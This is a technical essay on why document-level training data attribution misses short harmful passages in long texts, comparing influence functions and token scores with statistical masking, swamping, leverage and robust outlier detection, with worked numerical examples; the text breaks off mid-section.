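# Why harmful passages escape document-level training data attribution, and how much the statistics of masking explains

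## Training data attribution and the unit it scores

Training data attribution means estimating how much each piece of training data contributed to a given behaviour of a model. Developers of large language models mostly use it after a model has done something wrong, such as insulting a user or repeating a false claim, to try to find which of the millions of training texts led to that behaviour. Usually, each text gets one score, and the texts are ranked by score.

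A web page of about 2,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) might be a thread about growing tomatoes, harmless except for a 20-token sentence in the middle that abuses an ethnic group. A developer looking for the source of a model's abusive outputs sees one score for the whole page. If that score is ordinary, the page lands far down the ranking and nobody opens it. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about real training data. Documents often run to thousands of tokens, most of them benign even when some are toxic, so a single score can miss the toxic part or treat the whole document as equally toxic.

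### What an influence function estimates

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, based on the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the text in the training data more probable. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so less probable tokens have a higher loss. A token at probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a token at 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. A training document is one text in the training data, and its loss is the sum or average of its token losses.

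The gradient of a loss has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, so a document's gradient shows which way training on that document moves the parameters.

The behaviour under investigation also has a gradient. It is represented by a query, which is the model output or set of outputs that the developer wants to trace back to the training data. Coalson and colleagues write a query as a prompt and a completion, and measure it by the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. One example can't represent the many forms of toxicity, so they average the gradients of a set of toxic queries.

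An influence function combines the two gradients. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into modern machine learning with a counterfactual question: "what would happen if we did not have this training point". The literal way to answer is to delete the point, train again and compare, which takes far too long to do for every point. Koh and Liang instead give the training point z a little extra weight in the training loss and work out how fast the trained parameters θ move as that weight grows from zero. For any measurable quantity f, such as the log-probability of a query, the result is

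influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

It is easiest to read from the right:

- ∇L(z, θ) is the training gradient, the gradient of the loss on z.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that records how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, damps movements that would raise the loss on much of the other training data and enlarges movements that would cost little. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.
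- ∇f(θ) is the query gradient, the direction in which f rises fastest. The product measures how far the movement caused by z goes in that direction.

The formula has a minus sign because training moves against the gradient of the loss. When f is a log-probability, a positive score predicts that more weight on z makes the query output more likely, and a negative score predicts the reverse. Multiplying the influence by −1/n predicts the effect of removing z from a training set of n points.

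A toy case shows that this estimate is approximate. The model is a single number fitted to ten measurements, nine of them 0 and one of them 10, with half the squared distance as the loss. The best fit is the mean, 1. For the measurement at 10, the training gradient is −9 and H is 1, so its influence on the fit is 9, and the formula predicts that removing it will lower the fit by 0.9. Removing it actually lowers the fit by 1. The small error arises because the formula extrapolates to full removal from the slope at the present fit.

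In simple models the error often stays small. Koh and Liang took the 500 training images with the largest scores for a basic classifier of handwritten digits, removed each one in turn and retrained the model. The measured changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones. Large neural networks are harder because the derivation assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters, which isn't true for language models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of H called EK-FAC that treats the layers of the network as independent. They caution that influence functions in neural networks match the original counterfactual poorly. The scores instead approximate how the model would shift if it had to fit z a little better while a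 penalty kept its parameters and its other outputs close to their current values. A high score for the tomato page would therefore be evidence about a small adjustment to the finished model. To learn what a model trained without the page would do, a developer needs a retraining test, which means removing or changing the flagged data, training again and measuring whether the behaviour changes.

### Cheaper ways to score a text

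Influence functions are slow. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), scoring 1,000 training examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions and 57 seconds with a method that uses only the model's internal states. Several faster families of methods are therefore in common use.

Gradient similarity leaves out H and scores a document by how well its gradient lines up with the query's. When Koh and Liang left H out of the scoring for their digit classifier, every training image with the same label as the test image was scored as helpful, although many of those images made the test prediction worse.

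Methods that compare internal representations score a document by how closely its activations resemble the query's. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. These methods do not use gradients.

Keyword retrieval does not use the model. Its standard formula, BM25, comes from search engines and ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found that agreement between these families was low and varied with the task. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, they compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks, with similarity scores from separate text-embedding models as a further family. The choice of query also biases the scores. Kowal and colleagues argue that scoring against a single example favours training texts that share its surface wording, even when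 the developer cares about a broad trait such as flattery. A harmful page can therefore rank low for reasons unrelated to its length.

Long documents are also a problem for methods that need less compute. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a representation method that compares only the final layer's state at the last token. Abuse in the middle of the tomato thread can affect this score only through its effect on that state, 1,000 tokens later. A common variant averages the states of all the tokens, which gives the abusive sentence one percent of the weight.

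### Where the units come from

The unit is the piece of data that receives one score. It can be a token, a span (a run of neighbouring tokens inside a document), a document or a group of documents. The mathematics does not require any particular unit. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that works at any granularity, down to single tokens. But the unit is usually whatever the training pipeline happens to produce.

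In fine-tuning for chat, the natural unit is one instruction with its response. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores such pairs and, following standard practice, computes the loss only on the response tokens. The instruction affects the score as context, but its tokens add no loss.

The unit is less clear in pretraining, the long first stage on web text. Graphics processors work most efficiently on sequences of equal length, but web pages vary in length, so the common practice is to join all documents into one stream and cut it at fixed intervals. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a sequence length of 8. The cuts fall after tokens 8, 16 and 24 and split three of the documents. The second sequence holds the last six tokens of the first document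 and the first two of the next, so its score is not a score for either document alone. *Packing Analysis* (2024) describes the same procedure for training conversations. Documents can also be split unintentionally. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) notes that NeMo, a widely used training framework, may split them at random across training examples unless developers bring the examples to the right length beforehand.

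Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which the company cut into sequences of 16,000 tokens. One sequence could hold eight pages the size of the tomato thread, so the abusive sentence, which makes up one percent of its page, would make up only about an eighth of one percent of the sequence. The company cut long documents at new random points on each pass through the data, so a passage could be whole in one pass and split in the next. Every span keeps a link to its source document, and the model predicts each token using only earlier tokens from the same document. A developer with those records could reassemble the pages and score each one separately. In the next stage of training, on more specialised data, the company kept documents whole and dropped any that were too long.

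The same report describes how Reflection AI tried to keep test questions out of its training data. A short question in a long document is easy to miss if the filter measures what share of the document matches the question. Reflection AI instead measured what share of the question's distinct 13-token sequences appeared in the document, so the document's length didn't matter, and removed the document if that share was 30 percent or more. Attribution can't use this method directly, because the developer has the text of the test question but doesn't know in advance what the harmful passage says.

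### What developers want from the search

Developers trace a model's behaviour to its training data so that they can remove or repair the examples responsible, or audit how the behaviour arose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. Staff found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", and that one reward signal in its training favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. A search of the fine-tuning data for the later GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out training data that contained the creature words.

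Keyword search could do that part of the job because the habit consisted of words. Other faults have no telltale words to search for. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used clues from the model's internal states to find malformed training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Because the fault was the mismatch between prompt and response, a search that looked at either one alone would have found nothing odd.

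A flagged example can be repaired instead of deleted. Luo and colleagues keep the instruction and rewrite the response, while Coalson and colleagues leave the document in place and train the model to give its toxic tokens a lower probability. The second method requires knowing where in the document the toxic tokens are, which a document-level score doesn't show.

A search can be judged by its precision, the share of flagged units that are actually harmful, and its recall, the share of harmful units that it flagged. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) set up a test of this kind by mixing fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless chats and flagging the units with the highest scores. Suppose there are 50 unsafe examples and a developer flags the top 100 units, 40 of them unsafe. Precision is 40 percent and recall is 80 percent. Because harmful units are rare, flagging at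 random would give a precision of only about half a percent. Yu and colleagues use a variant called Recall@N. If N documents teach a fact, Recall@N is the fraction of them that appear among the N highest-ranked documents.

Both measures depend on the unit. If the developer flags the tomato thread, the flag is correct when counting documents, but its precision is one percent when counting tokens, because it covers 1,980 harmless tokens and only 20 abusive ones. Labels record what people or classifiers judge to be harmful, and Kowal and colleagues observed that examples with the same label differ in how strongly they misalign a model. High precision against labels is therefore good evidence that a method finds objectionable text, but weaker evidence that it finds the text that causes the behaviour.

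### Masked, or lost some other way?

In statistics, masking is the failure to detect an outlier or influential point because that point, or others like it, distorts the fit or the measure used to detect it. Swamping is the false flagging of a good point because outliers have distorted either one.

Harmful data are masked, in the statistical sense, when they distort the fitted model, or the scale on which the developer compares scores, so much that they no longer stand out. A 20-token passage of abuse on a page about tomatoes usually isn't masked in this sense. It can disappear because the page's score averages it with 1,980 tokens unrelated to the query. It can also leave a weak signal because the trained model already predicts it with confidence, or because a hundred other pages carry the same abuse, so removing any one page changes little.

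When attribution misses a harmful passage, the passage may be masked, or its signal may be lost for another reason, such as averaging over a long page. What a developer should try next depends on the cause. A fit that resists outliers can expose a masked point, but it doesn't address averaging. Scoring smaller units does, though it won't correct a distorted model.

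## Masking and swamping in the statistics of outliers

Statisticians encountered masking when deciding whether to discard suspicious measurements. An outlier is an observation that seems inconsistent with the rest of the data, perhaps because someone misread an instrument or mixed in a value from another source. A common check measures how many standard deviations each value lies from the mean and rejects any value beyond a fixed limit. But the mean and standard deviation are calculated with the outliers included, so outliers can shift the mean towards themselves and increase the standard deviation, which makes them harder to detect.

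Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and A Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, examined a rejection rule that William R. Thompson had published the year before. The rule let an experimenter set the rate of false alarms exactly, for example at an average of one good value rejected in every ten samples of good data. Pearson and Chandra Sekar applied the rule at that setting to five small samples that plainly contained outliers. It identified an outlier in only one of them, a sample with a single stray value.

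Thompson's rule can never reject two values from a sample of ten, because the second-largest score can't reach the rule's limit. Each score is a value's deviation from the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is calculated with N rather than N − 1, so the squared scores add up to N. If one score is very large, little remains for the others. The largest can reach √(N − 1), but the second largest can't exceed √(N/2). For ten values, that maximum is 2.236, below Thompson's limit of 2.295. Rejecting two values first becomes possible with a sample of eleven, where the maximum is 2.345 and the limit is 2.343. Rejecting more than two takes at least 22 values, and more than three takes at least 32.

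An obvious response is to reject the worst value, recompute the mean and standard deviation, and repeat until no value fails the test. Pearson and Chandra Sekar pointed out that this procedure "may never get started at all". When two outliers lie close together in a small sample, neither fails the first round.

### Ten outliers among a hundred values

The simplest case shows how far this can go. Of n values, k sit at the same distant point a and the rest sit at zero. The mean is ka/n, so each outlier lies a(n − k)/n from it. The squared deviations add up to a²k(n − k)/n, and dividing that by n − 1 gives the square of the sample standard deviation. Both the deviation and the standard deviation are proportional to a, so a cancels, and each outlier's distance from the mean in standard deviations is

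√((n − k)(n − 1) / (nk))

For n = 100 the formula gives:

| Outliers (k) | Distance of each from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.90 |
| 2 | 6.96 |
| 5 | 4.34 |
| 9 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 2.985 |
| 20 | 1.99 |

A rule that rejects values more than three standard deviations from the mean catches nine such outliers but misses all of them when there are ten, whether they sit at 5 or at 5 million. In real data the good values also vary, which increases the standard deviation and lowers the outliers' scores further.

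The share of outliers matters more here than their number. At ten percent, the formula reduces to 3√((n − 1)/n), which stays just below 3 for a sample of any size. At one percent, such as 100 outliers among 10,000 values, each outlier can score up to 9.95. Harmful documents usually make up far less than a tenth of a training set, so they are unlikely to hide one another just by increasing the spread of the document scores.

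A single extreme value can hide a milder one, though. In a sample of 98 zeros, a 10 and a 1,000, the mean is 10.1 and the standard deviation is about 100, so the 10 looks ordinary. Repeated rejection works here because once the 1,000 is removed, the 10 is almost ten standard deviations from the new mean. It fails when a cluster of similar outliers prevents the first rejection.

### The median and the breakdown point

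One way out is to use a centre and a spread that a few outliers can't move. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, illustrate this with ten numbers: 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6 twice each, 2.4 and 2.5 once each, and then 8.2 and 8.3. The last two are obvious to the eye, yet they lie only 1.87 and 1.91 standard deviations from the mean. (The formula above gives 1.90 for two equal outliers in ten.)

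Iglewicz and Hoaglin replace the mean with the median, 2.45, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), 0.15. The MAD is the median of the values' absolute distances from their median. The modified score is 0.6745 times a value's distance from the median, divided by the MAD. The factor 0.6745 makes the result comparable with an ordinary score when the data follow a normal distribution. On this scale 8.2 and 8.3 score about 26, far above the suggested limit of 3.5, and the good values all score between -1.6 and 1.6.

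The breakdown point measures this kind of resistance. Iglewicz and Hoaglin define it as the largest proportion of the data that arbitrary values can replace without sending the estimate to infinity. It is zero for the mean and the standard deviation, because replacing a single value can send either to infinity. It is close to half for the median, which stays finite in a sample of ten when up to four values are replaced.

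Davies and Gather (1993), in *The identification of multiple outliers*, extended the idea from estimates to detection rules. They defined an outlier region, a range of values so extreme that the good data would rarely produce them, and judged a rule by how well it found the observations in that region. Rules based on robust statistics such as the median reached the highest possible breakdown points, as did outward testing, which starts with the least extreme suspects and works outwards. The robust rules did better in the worst case. The three-deviation rule does worse than both, because it can miss every member of a cluster that makes up a tenth of the data, however far the cluster lies from the rest.

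### Where the terms came from

Pearson and Chandra Sekar described masking without using the word. Forty years later, Fieller used "masking" in his University of Hull doctoral thesis, *Some Problems Related to the Rejection of Outlying Observations* (1976), for the case in which several outliers inflate the estimated variance so much that a test of the most extreme one fails to detect it. He credited Pearson and Chandra Sekar, and a 1972 paper by Tietjen and Moore, with discussing such cases. Swamping appears to originate in the thesis, whose foreword lists it among the contributions.

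Fieller's definition of swamping was narrower than today's. In Fieller's sense, swamping arises when a statistician tests several suspected outliers together to avoid masking. Take the numbers 1 to 9 and a single outlier, 100. A test that Frank Grubbs proposed in 1950 removes the two largest values, 9 and 100, and compares the sum of squared deviations among the remaining values with the original sum. The sum falls from 8,182.5 to 42, about half a percent of the original, so both values count as outliers under the test. Nearly all of the reduction comes from removing 100, and 9 is flagged only because it was tested together with 100.

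Later work uses the term more broadly. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2017) treats masking as a problem of false negatives and swamping as one of false positives. This usage is convenient for counting errors but too broad for explaining them, because a detector can also miss a bad point when no outlier has distorted the fit or the scale used to judge the points.

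### Leverage, residuals and the effect of deleting a point

In regression, observations are compared with a fitted line or surface. Each observation has a response y and a list of predictor values x. Least squares chooses p coefficients to minimize the sum of squared residuals, where a residual e is the difference between the observed response and the fitted one. A bad observation can go undetected because it pulls the fit towards itself, which shrinks its residual.

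Leverage measures how strongly a point's position lets it do this. If X is the table of predictor values, with one row per observation, the leverage of observation i is

hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

For a straight line, the leverage of point i is 1/n plus the ratio of xᵢ's squared distance from the average x to the sum of all such squared distances. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and averages p/n. It depends only on the predictors, so a point can have high leverage and still lie exactly on the line.

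If yᵢ rises by one unit and the model is refitted, the fitted value at that point rises by its leverage, hᵢ, and the residual rises by only 1 − hᵢ. Suppose a point with leverage 0.9 would lie exactly on the line through the other points, but a recording error adds 10 to its response. The refitted line moves 9 units towards the point and leaves a residual of 1. An analyst who looks for large residuals may well miss the most damaging point in the data.

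Deleting the point reveals the full error, and least squares has an exact shortcut that avoids refitting. As Wisnowski (1999), in *Multiple Outliers in Linear Regression*, explains, the residual of point i from a line fitted without it is eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). In the example that is 1/0.1, or 10. The coefficients change by

b − b₍ᵢ₎ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)

where b₍ᵢ₎ is the fit without point i. An influence function, extrapolated to full removal, gives the same expression without the division by 1 − hᵢ. In the earlier example of the mean of ten measurements, each has leverage 0.1, which is why the prediction fell only a tenth short. At leverage 0.9 the influence function predicts only a tenth of the actual change.

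Cook's distance, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed in 1977, combines the residual and the leverage into one measure of how far a point moves the whole fit:

Dᵢ = (rᵢ²/p) × hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where rᵢ = eᵢ/(s√(1 − hᵢ))

Here s is the estimated standard deviation of the errors. A point far from the line but in the middle of the predictor values has a large r and a small D, because it has little leverage. Many textbooks treat a D above 1 as a warning, according to Steiger's university lectures, *Outliers, Leverage, and Influence*. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch added related measures in 1980. Wisnowski describes two of them. DFBETAS measures how much removing a point changes each coefficient, and DFFITS measures how much it changes the point's own fitted value.

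All of these measures delete one point at a time, which works well with a single outlier because the remaining points are all good. Suppose instead that m identical bad points lie together, 10 units from the line through the good points, and that each would have leverage 0.9 if it were the only bad point. Their remoteness computed from the good points alone, a = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, is then 9. In the fit to all the points, each bad point has leverage a/(1 + ma) and residual 10/(1 + ma). After one bad point is deleted, its distance from the refitted line is 10/(1 + (m − 1)a).

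| Identical bad points | Leverage of each | Residual of each | Distance from the line after deleting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

A second bad point cuts the distance from 10 to 1, because it keeps the fitted line in place when the first is deleted. Cook's distance is affected even more. It is proportional to the leverage times the square of the last column, divided by s², and that product falls from 90 to 0.47. Leverage also falls, so a search for remote predictor values becomes less sensitive as the cluster grows. Atkinson (2009), in *Regression Diagnostics and the Forward Search*, shows a case with 21 observations in which four such points are not visible in the deletion residuals.

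Two points can therefore mask each other in regression if they are remote enough, whereas masking takes a tenth of the sample when outliers are judged by the mean and standard deviation. Sufficient remoteness is hard to reach when the data are plentiful and the model is simple. For a line through 1,000 good points, a remoteness of 9 puts the bad points about 95 standard deviations from the centre of x. Sufficient remoteness is much easier to reach when the number of coefficients approaches the number of observations, because the average leverage, p/n, then approaches 1.

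The same distorted line can swamp good points. As it tilts towards the cluster, it moves away from good observations elsewhere, often near the ends of the range, and their residuals grow. An analyst who deletes the point with the largest residual may then remove a good one, which gives the cluster even more influence on the fit.

### Finding a clean part of the data

Deleting whole groups would solve the problem if the analyst knew which group to delete. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch extended their measures to groups, but the number of possible groups grows very fast with group size. A hundred observations contain 4,950 pairs and about 17 trillion groups of ten.

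The forward search works in the other direction. Instead of starting with all the data and removing suspects, it starts with a few observations that are probably clean and adds the rest in order of how well they fit. Atkinson and Riani (2006), in *Distribution Theory and Simulations for Tests of Outliers in Regression*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw many subsets of p observations, just enough to determine the coefficients. Fit the model to each one and compute the squared residuals of all n observations. Keep the subset whose fit gives the smallest median squared residual. Atkinson and Riani tried 1,000 subsets.
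2. Fit the model by least squares to the current subset of m observations, and compute residuals for all n.
3. Among the observations outside the subset, find the one that agrees best with the fit, after allowing for its leverage, and test whether it is an outlier. If it is, so are all the others outside.
4. Form the next subset from the m + 1 observations with the smallest residuals, and repeat until every observation is in.

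In the example with identical bad points, if the starting subset is clean, every bad point lies about 10 units from the line, however many there are, because none of them is used in the fit. Late in the search, the first bad point has to join the subset. The fit then shifts towards the cluster, and Atkinson notes that several more bad points may enter at once while good observations leave. A plot of all the residuals against m shows this as a sudden change, which would not be visible in a single fit to the full data.

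A search that starts from a random subset of the data depends on that subset being clean, meaning free of bad observations. If a tenth of the observations are bad, a random subset of three is clean about 73 percent of the time. A subset of 50 is clean about 0.5 percent of the time, so 1,000 draws yield around five clean ones. A model with 100 coefficients needs a subset of at least 100, which is clean less than 0.003 percent of the time, so 1,000 draws would usually yield none.

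Robust regression changes the fitting criterion. Least median of squares, the criterion in step 1, chooses the coefficients that minimise the median squared residual. Almost half the observations can lie anywhere without affecting that median much, so the line follows the majority and the outliers keep large residuals. Least trimmed squares minimises the sum of only the smaller squared residuals.

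This protection reduces precision. Wisnowski notes that these estimators fit clean data less well than least squares does, and that they can still fail when the outliers have extreme predictor values. Compound estimators are meant to correct these weaknesses by starting from a robust fit and then giving less weight to observations that are remote or fit badly. The analyst can also inspect the final weights, since an observation with a weight near zero is a candidate outlier.

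### Why catching more outliers flags more good points

A lower limit catches milder outliers but also flags extreme values in the good data. A boxplot, for example, is a standard chart that marks values far outside the middle half of the data. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that, with the usual cutoff of 1.5 times the width of the middle half, a boxplot flags at least one value in 52 percent of samples of 100 good values from a normal distribution. With a cutoff of 3 times that width, it does so in 0.3 percent of samples.

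Rules that resist masking can also flag too many good points, because they judge each point against a small, central part of the data, which varies less than the whole. In normally distributed data, the central half has a standard deviation only 0.38 times that of the full distribution. A rule that treated this as the true spread and rejected every point more than three such deviations from the center would flag about a quarter of the good points. The factor 0.6745 in the modified score provides the needed correction to the scale.

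The correction is hard to get right. Robust distances measure how far each observation lies from a robust centre. Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli recall Cook and Hawkins's 1990 warning that this method may find "outliers everywhere". Its actual false alarm rate could be much higher than the 1 or 5 percent the analyst chose.

Hadi and Simonoff's 1993 method had the opposite fault. It also built up a clean subset and tested the next observation, but it set its limits as if the central part of the data were a complete sample. Atkinson and Riani show that this makes the limits far too high for most of the search. A 2001 simulation study by Wisnowski, Montgomery and Simpson had found that the method missed moderate outliers and gave very few false alarms, and recommended a nominal significance level of 20 percent. Atkinson and Riani found that the limits at this level were still too high in the middle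 of the search and were now too low at the end. The method then caught more outliers, but it also flagged more good points when the data had few or no outliers.

Repeated testing also raises false alarms. Atkinson and Riani simulated clean data sets of 100 observations, fitted a model with three coefficients, and tested each step of the forward search against a limit that clean data should cross 5 percent of the time at that step. In the second half of the search alone, 55 percent of the data sets crossed the limit at least once. Requiring three crossings in a row reduced the figure to 23 percent. An analyst can avoid these false alarms by setting stricter limits, but will then miss milder outliers.

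Zhao and colleagues designed a method to address this conflict. To judge a point, they draw many random subsets of the other observations and measure how much adding the point to each subset changes the correlations between the predictors and the response. Their Max statistic takes the largest of these changes. It can expose a masked outlier even if only one subset excludes the outliers that hide it, but one badly contaminated subset can make a good point look like an outlier. The Min statistic takes the smallest change, which protects good points but misses masked outliers. The full method uses both statistics to assemble a clean subset and then tests every other observation against it.

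### Single bad cells in long rows

The methods so far keep, reject or reweight whole observations, which are the rows of a table whose columns are variables. Often only one entry in a row, or cell, is wrong, as when a decimal point is misplaced in an otherwise accurate medical record. *Propagation of Outliers in Multivariate Data* (Alqallaf, Van Aelst, Yohai and Zamar, 2009) studies the effects of errors that occur in cells independently of one another.

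If each cell is bad with probability ε and a row has d cells, the chance that the row contains at least one bad cell is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ

For ε = 0.001 and d = 1,000, only one cell in a thousand is bad, but 63 percent of rows contain at least one bad cell. The proportion of contaminated rows passes one half at 693 cells per row, and beyond that point robust methods that require a majority of clean rows no longer have one.

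Discarding the contaminated rows would waste a lot of good data. A table of 1,000 such rows has a million cells, of which about 1,000 are bad. Removing every row with a bad cell would delete about 632,000 cells, or about 631 good ones for each bad one.

Finding those rows from a single score per row is also difficult. Suppose the 1,000 cells in a row are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the row's score is the sum of their squared deviations. Good rows then have an average score of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. A bad cell five standard deviations out is obvious on its own, but it adds only about 24 to the row's score. It would have to lie more than 11 standard deviations out to raise an average row's score by three of the score's standard deviations. The cell is missed because of dilution, the weakening of a local signal inside a large total, rather than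 because outliers have distorted the mean or standard deviation used for comparison.

Cellwise methods test each cell separately. *Detecting Deviating Data Cells* (Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche, 2018) predicts each cell from related columns in the same row and flags it when the observed value is too far from the prediction. In later work, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw estimate averages and correlations while setting aside only the flagged cells, so the rest of each row still contributes.

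A document resembles a long row whose cells are tokens, but the methods don't carry over directly. A blood pressure column holds the same measurement in every row, but the 500th token of one page has no particular relation to the 500th token of another. Harmful text also tends to come in passages. If the same one cell in a thousand were bad but the bad cells came in runs of 20, only about 5 percent of the rows would contain any. Discarding those rows would still remove 49 good cells for every bad one.

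## How a document's score is built from its tokens

A language model's loss on a document is the sum of its losses on the document's tokens. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so for a document d of T tokens

L(d) = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

∇L(d) = ∇ℓ₁ + ∇ℓ₂ + … + ∇ℓ_T

where ℓₜ is the loss on token t, given the tokens before it. An influence function multiplies the document's gradient by −∇f(θ)ᵀH⁻¹, which is the same for every token. Each token therefore contributes its own part,

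τₜ = −∇f(θ)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓₜ

and the document score is τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T. The split adds no error to whatever error the influence function already has. Coalson and colleagues use these token scores to look for toxic text inside documents. Yu and colleagues average the token losses instead of adding them, which divides each score by T.

Adding up token scores favours long pages, while averaging them favours short ones. If the 20 abusive tokens in the tomato thread score 1 each and the other 1,980 score 0, the page has a sum of 20 and an average of 0.01. A 40-token post with two such tokens has a sum of 2 but an average of 0.05. Both methods rank pages of equal length in the same order.

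### What a token score measures

A token's score, τₜ, estimates the effect of leaving the token in the text but ignoring the model's loss on it during training. It does not estimate the effect of deleting the token, because deletion would also remove it as context for predicting later tokens.

Suppose the abusive sentence calls the ethnic group "vermin", and the group's name scores 0.2 and "vermin" scores 3. Deleting the name would also remove most of the 3, although the name contributes only 0.2 to the sum, because "vermin" in a gardening thread would then teach the model about pests.

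During training, Coalson and colleagues keep the flagged tokens as context and only reverse the sign of their loss, which fits the meaning of the scores better than deleting the tokens would.

Yu and colleagues divide the same total differently. In each layer of the network, they credit a position with the part of the gradient that passes through it. Later predictions use what the network computed at that position, so part of their gradient also counts towards it, and the group's name could receive some of the credit for "vermin". They caution that this is still a local gradient signal and not the effect of deleting a token, because each position's activations carry information from earlier tokens. This division also gives much of the credit for learning a word to the preceding position, where the model predicts it, so a developer who finds a high score on an innocent-looking token should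 check the token after it.

### A test for masking

A harmful passage can get a low score because of dilution, cancellation, saturation, redundancy or a distorted yardstick. The definition of masking suggests sorting these causes by whether the passage's score would stand out if the model were trained, and the curvature and thresholds computed, without any of the harmful data. If it would, the harmful data were masking the passage. Running this test would require already knowing which data are harmful. The sorting is also an interpretation, since statisticians defined masking for observations in a fitted model, not for tokens in a document.

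### Dilution and cancellation

A long page is enough to cause dilution. The abusive tokens add 20 to the tomato thread's score. A harmless page of the same length whose tokens score 0.02 each, perhaps because it shares the query's chatty style, reaches 40 and ranks higher. This is dilution rather than masking, because the harmless page ranks higher due to its length and style, not because of anything the harmful data did to the model. Training on clean data would therefore not change the ranking.

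In cancellation, negative token scores offset positive ones. Suppose another forum member posts a reply condemning the abuse, and 20 tokens of the reply score −0.9 each. The two passages together add 20 − 18 = 2 to the page's score. This offset happens within one page's total and doesn't depend on how other harmful data shaped the model, so cancellation isn't masking either.

Geneticists face the same problem when they search DNA for regions that affect a disease. Some variants in a region may raise a trait while others lower it. Li, Liu and Lin (2017), in *Simultaneous Detection of Signal Regions Using Quadratic Scan Statistics*, point out that methods based on a region's average lose power when such effects cancel, or when neutral variants dilute them. Their method adds up squared values instead, so opposite signs no longer offset each other.

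Squaring the token scores before summing them helps only if the region is short. Suppose each score includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over the 40 tokens of abuse and reply, the squared signal adds 36 to a total whose standard deviation on harmless text is about 9, a rise of four standard deviations. In the plain sum over the same tokens, the rise is only 0.3 standard deviations. Over the whole page, however, the sum of squares has a standard deviation of about 63, so an extra 36 is easy to miss. Squaring also discards the sign, so a passage that condemns abuse scores as high as one that contains it.

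### Saturation

Saturation comes from the loss function. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the actual next token has probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is −(1 − p). The derivative with respect to any other token's logit is that token's probability, and these other probabilities add up to 1 − p. Every part of the gradient therefore shrinks as p approaches 1.

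Yu and colleagues isolate this factor by comparing the usual loss, cross-entropy, with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction, and

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

The gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits always has a length between 1 and √2, however confident the model is. Nearly all of the shrinkage in the cross-entropy gradient therefore comes from the factor 1 − p.

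Suppose the 20 abusive tokens each score 1 when the model gives them a probability of 0.5. If further training raises the probability to 0.99 and the direction of the gradients stays the same, the factor of one minus the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Each token then scores 0.02, and the whole passage scores 0.4. An influence function estimates how the model would change if the passage had slightly more weight in training, so the low score is correct, because the model already predicts the text and would hardly change. That estimate does not tell a developer where the model learned the abuse.

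The factor 1 − p is a residual: the observed value is 1, because the token occurred, and the fitted value is p. Influence scores in least squares also contain a residual. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) writes the score as a leverage-like term times the residual, and proves that the score falls to zero as a single outlier moves far enough away in both its predictor and its response.

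A small example shows how misleading that can be. We fit a line through the origin to ten points at (1, 0) and one outlier at (a, a). Without the outlier, the slope is 0.

| a | Influence score of the outlier | Actual change in slope when it is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

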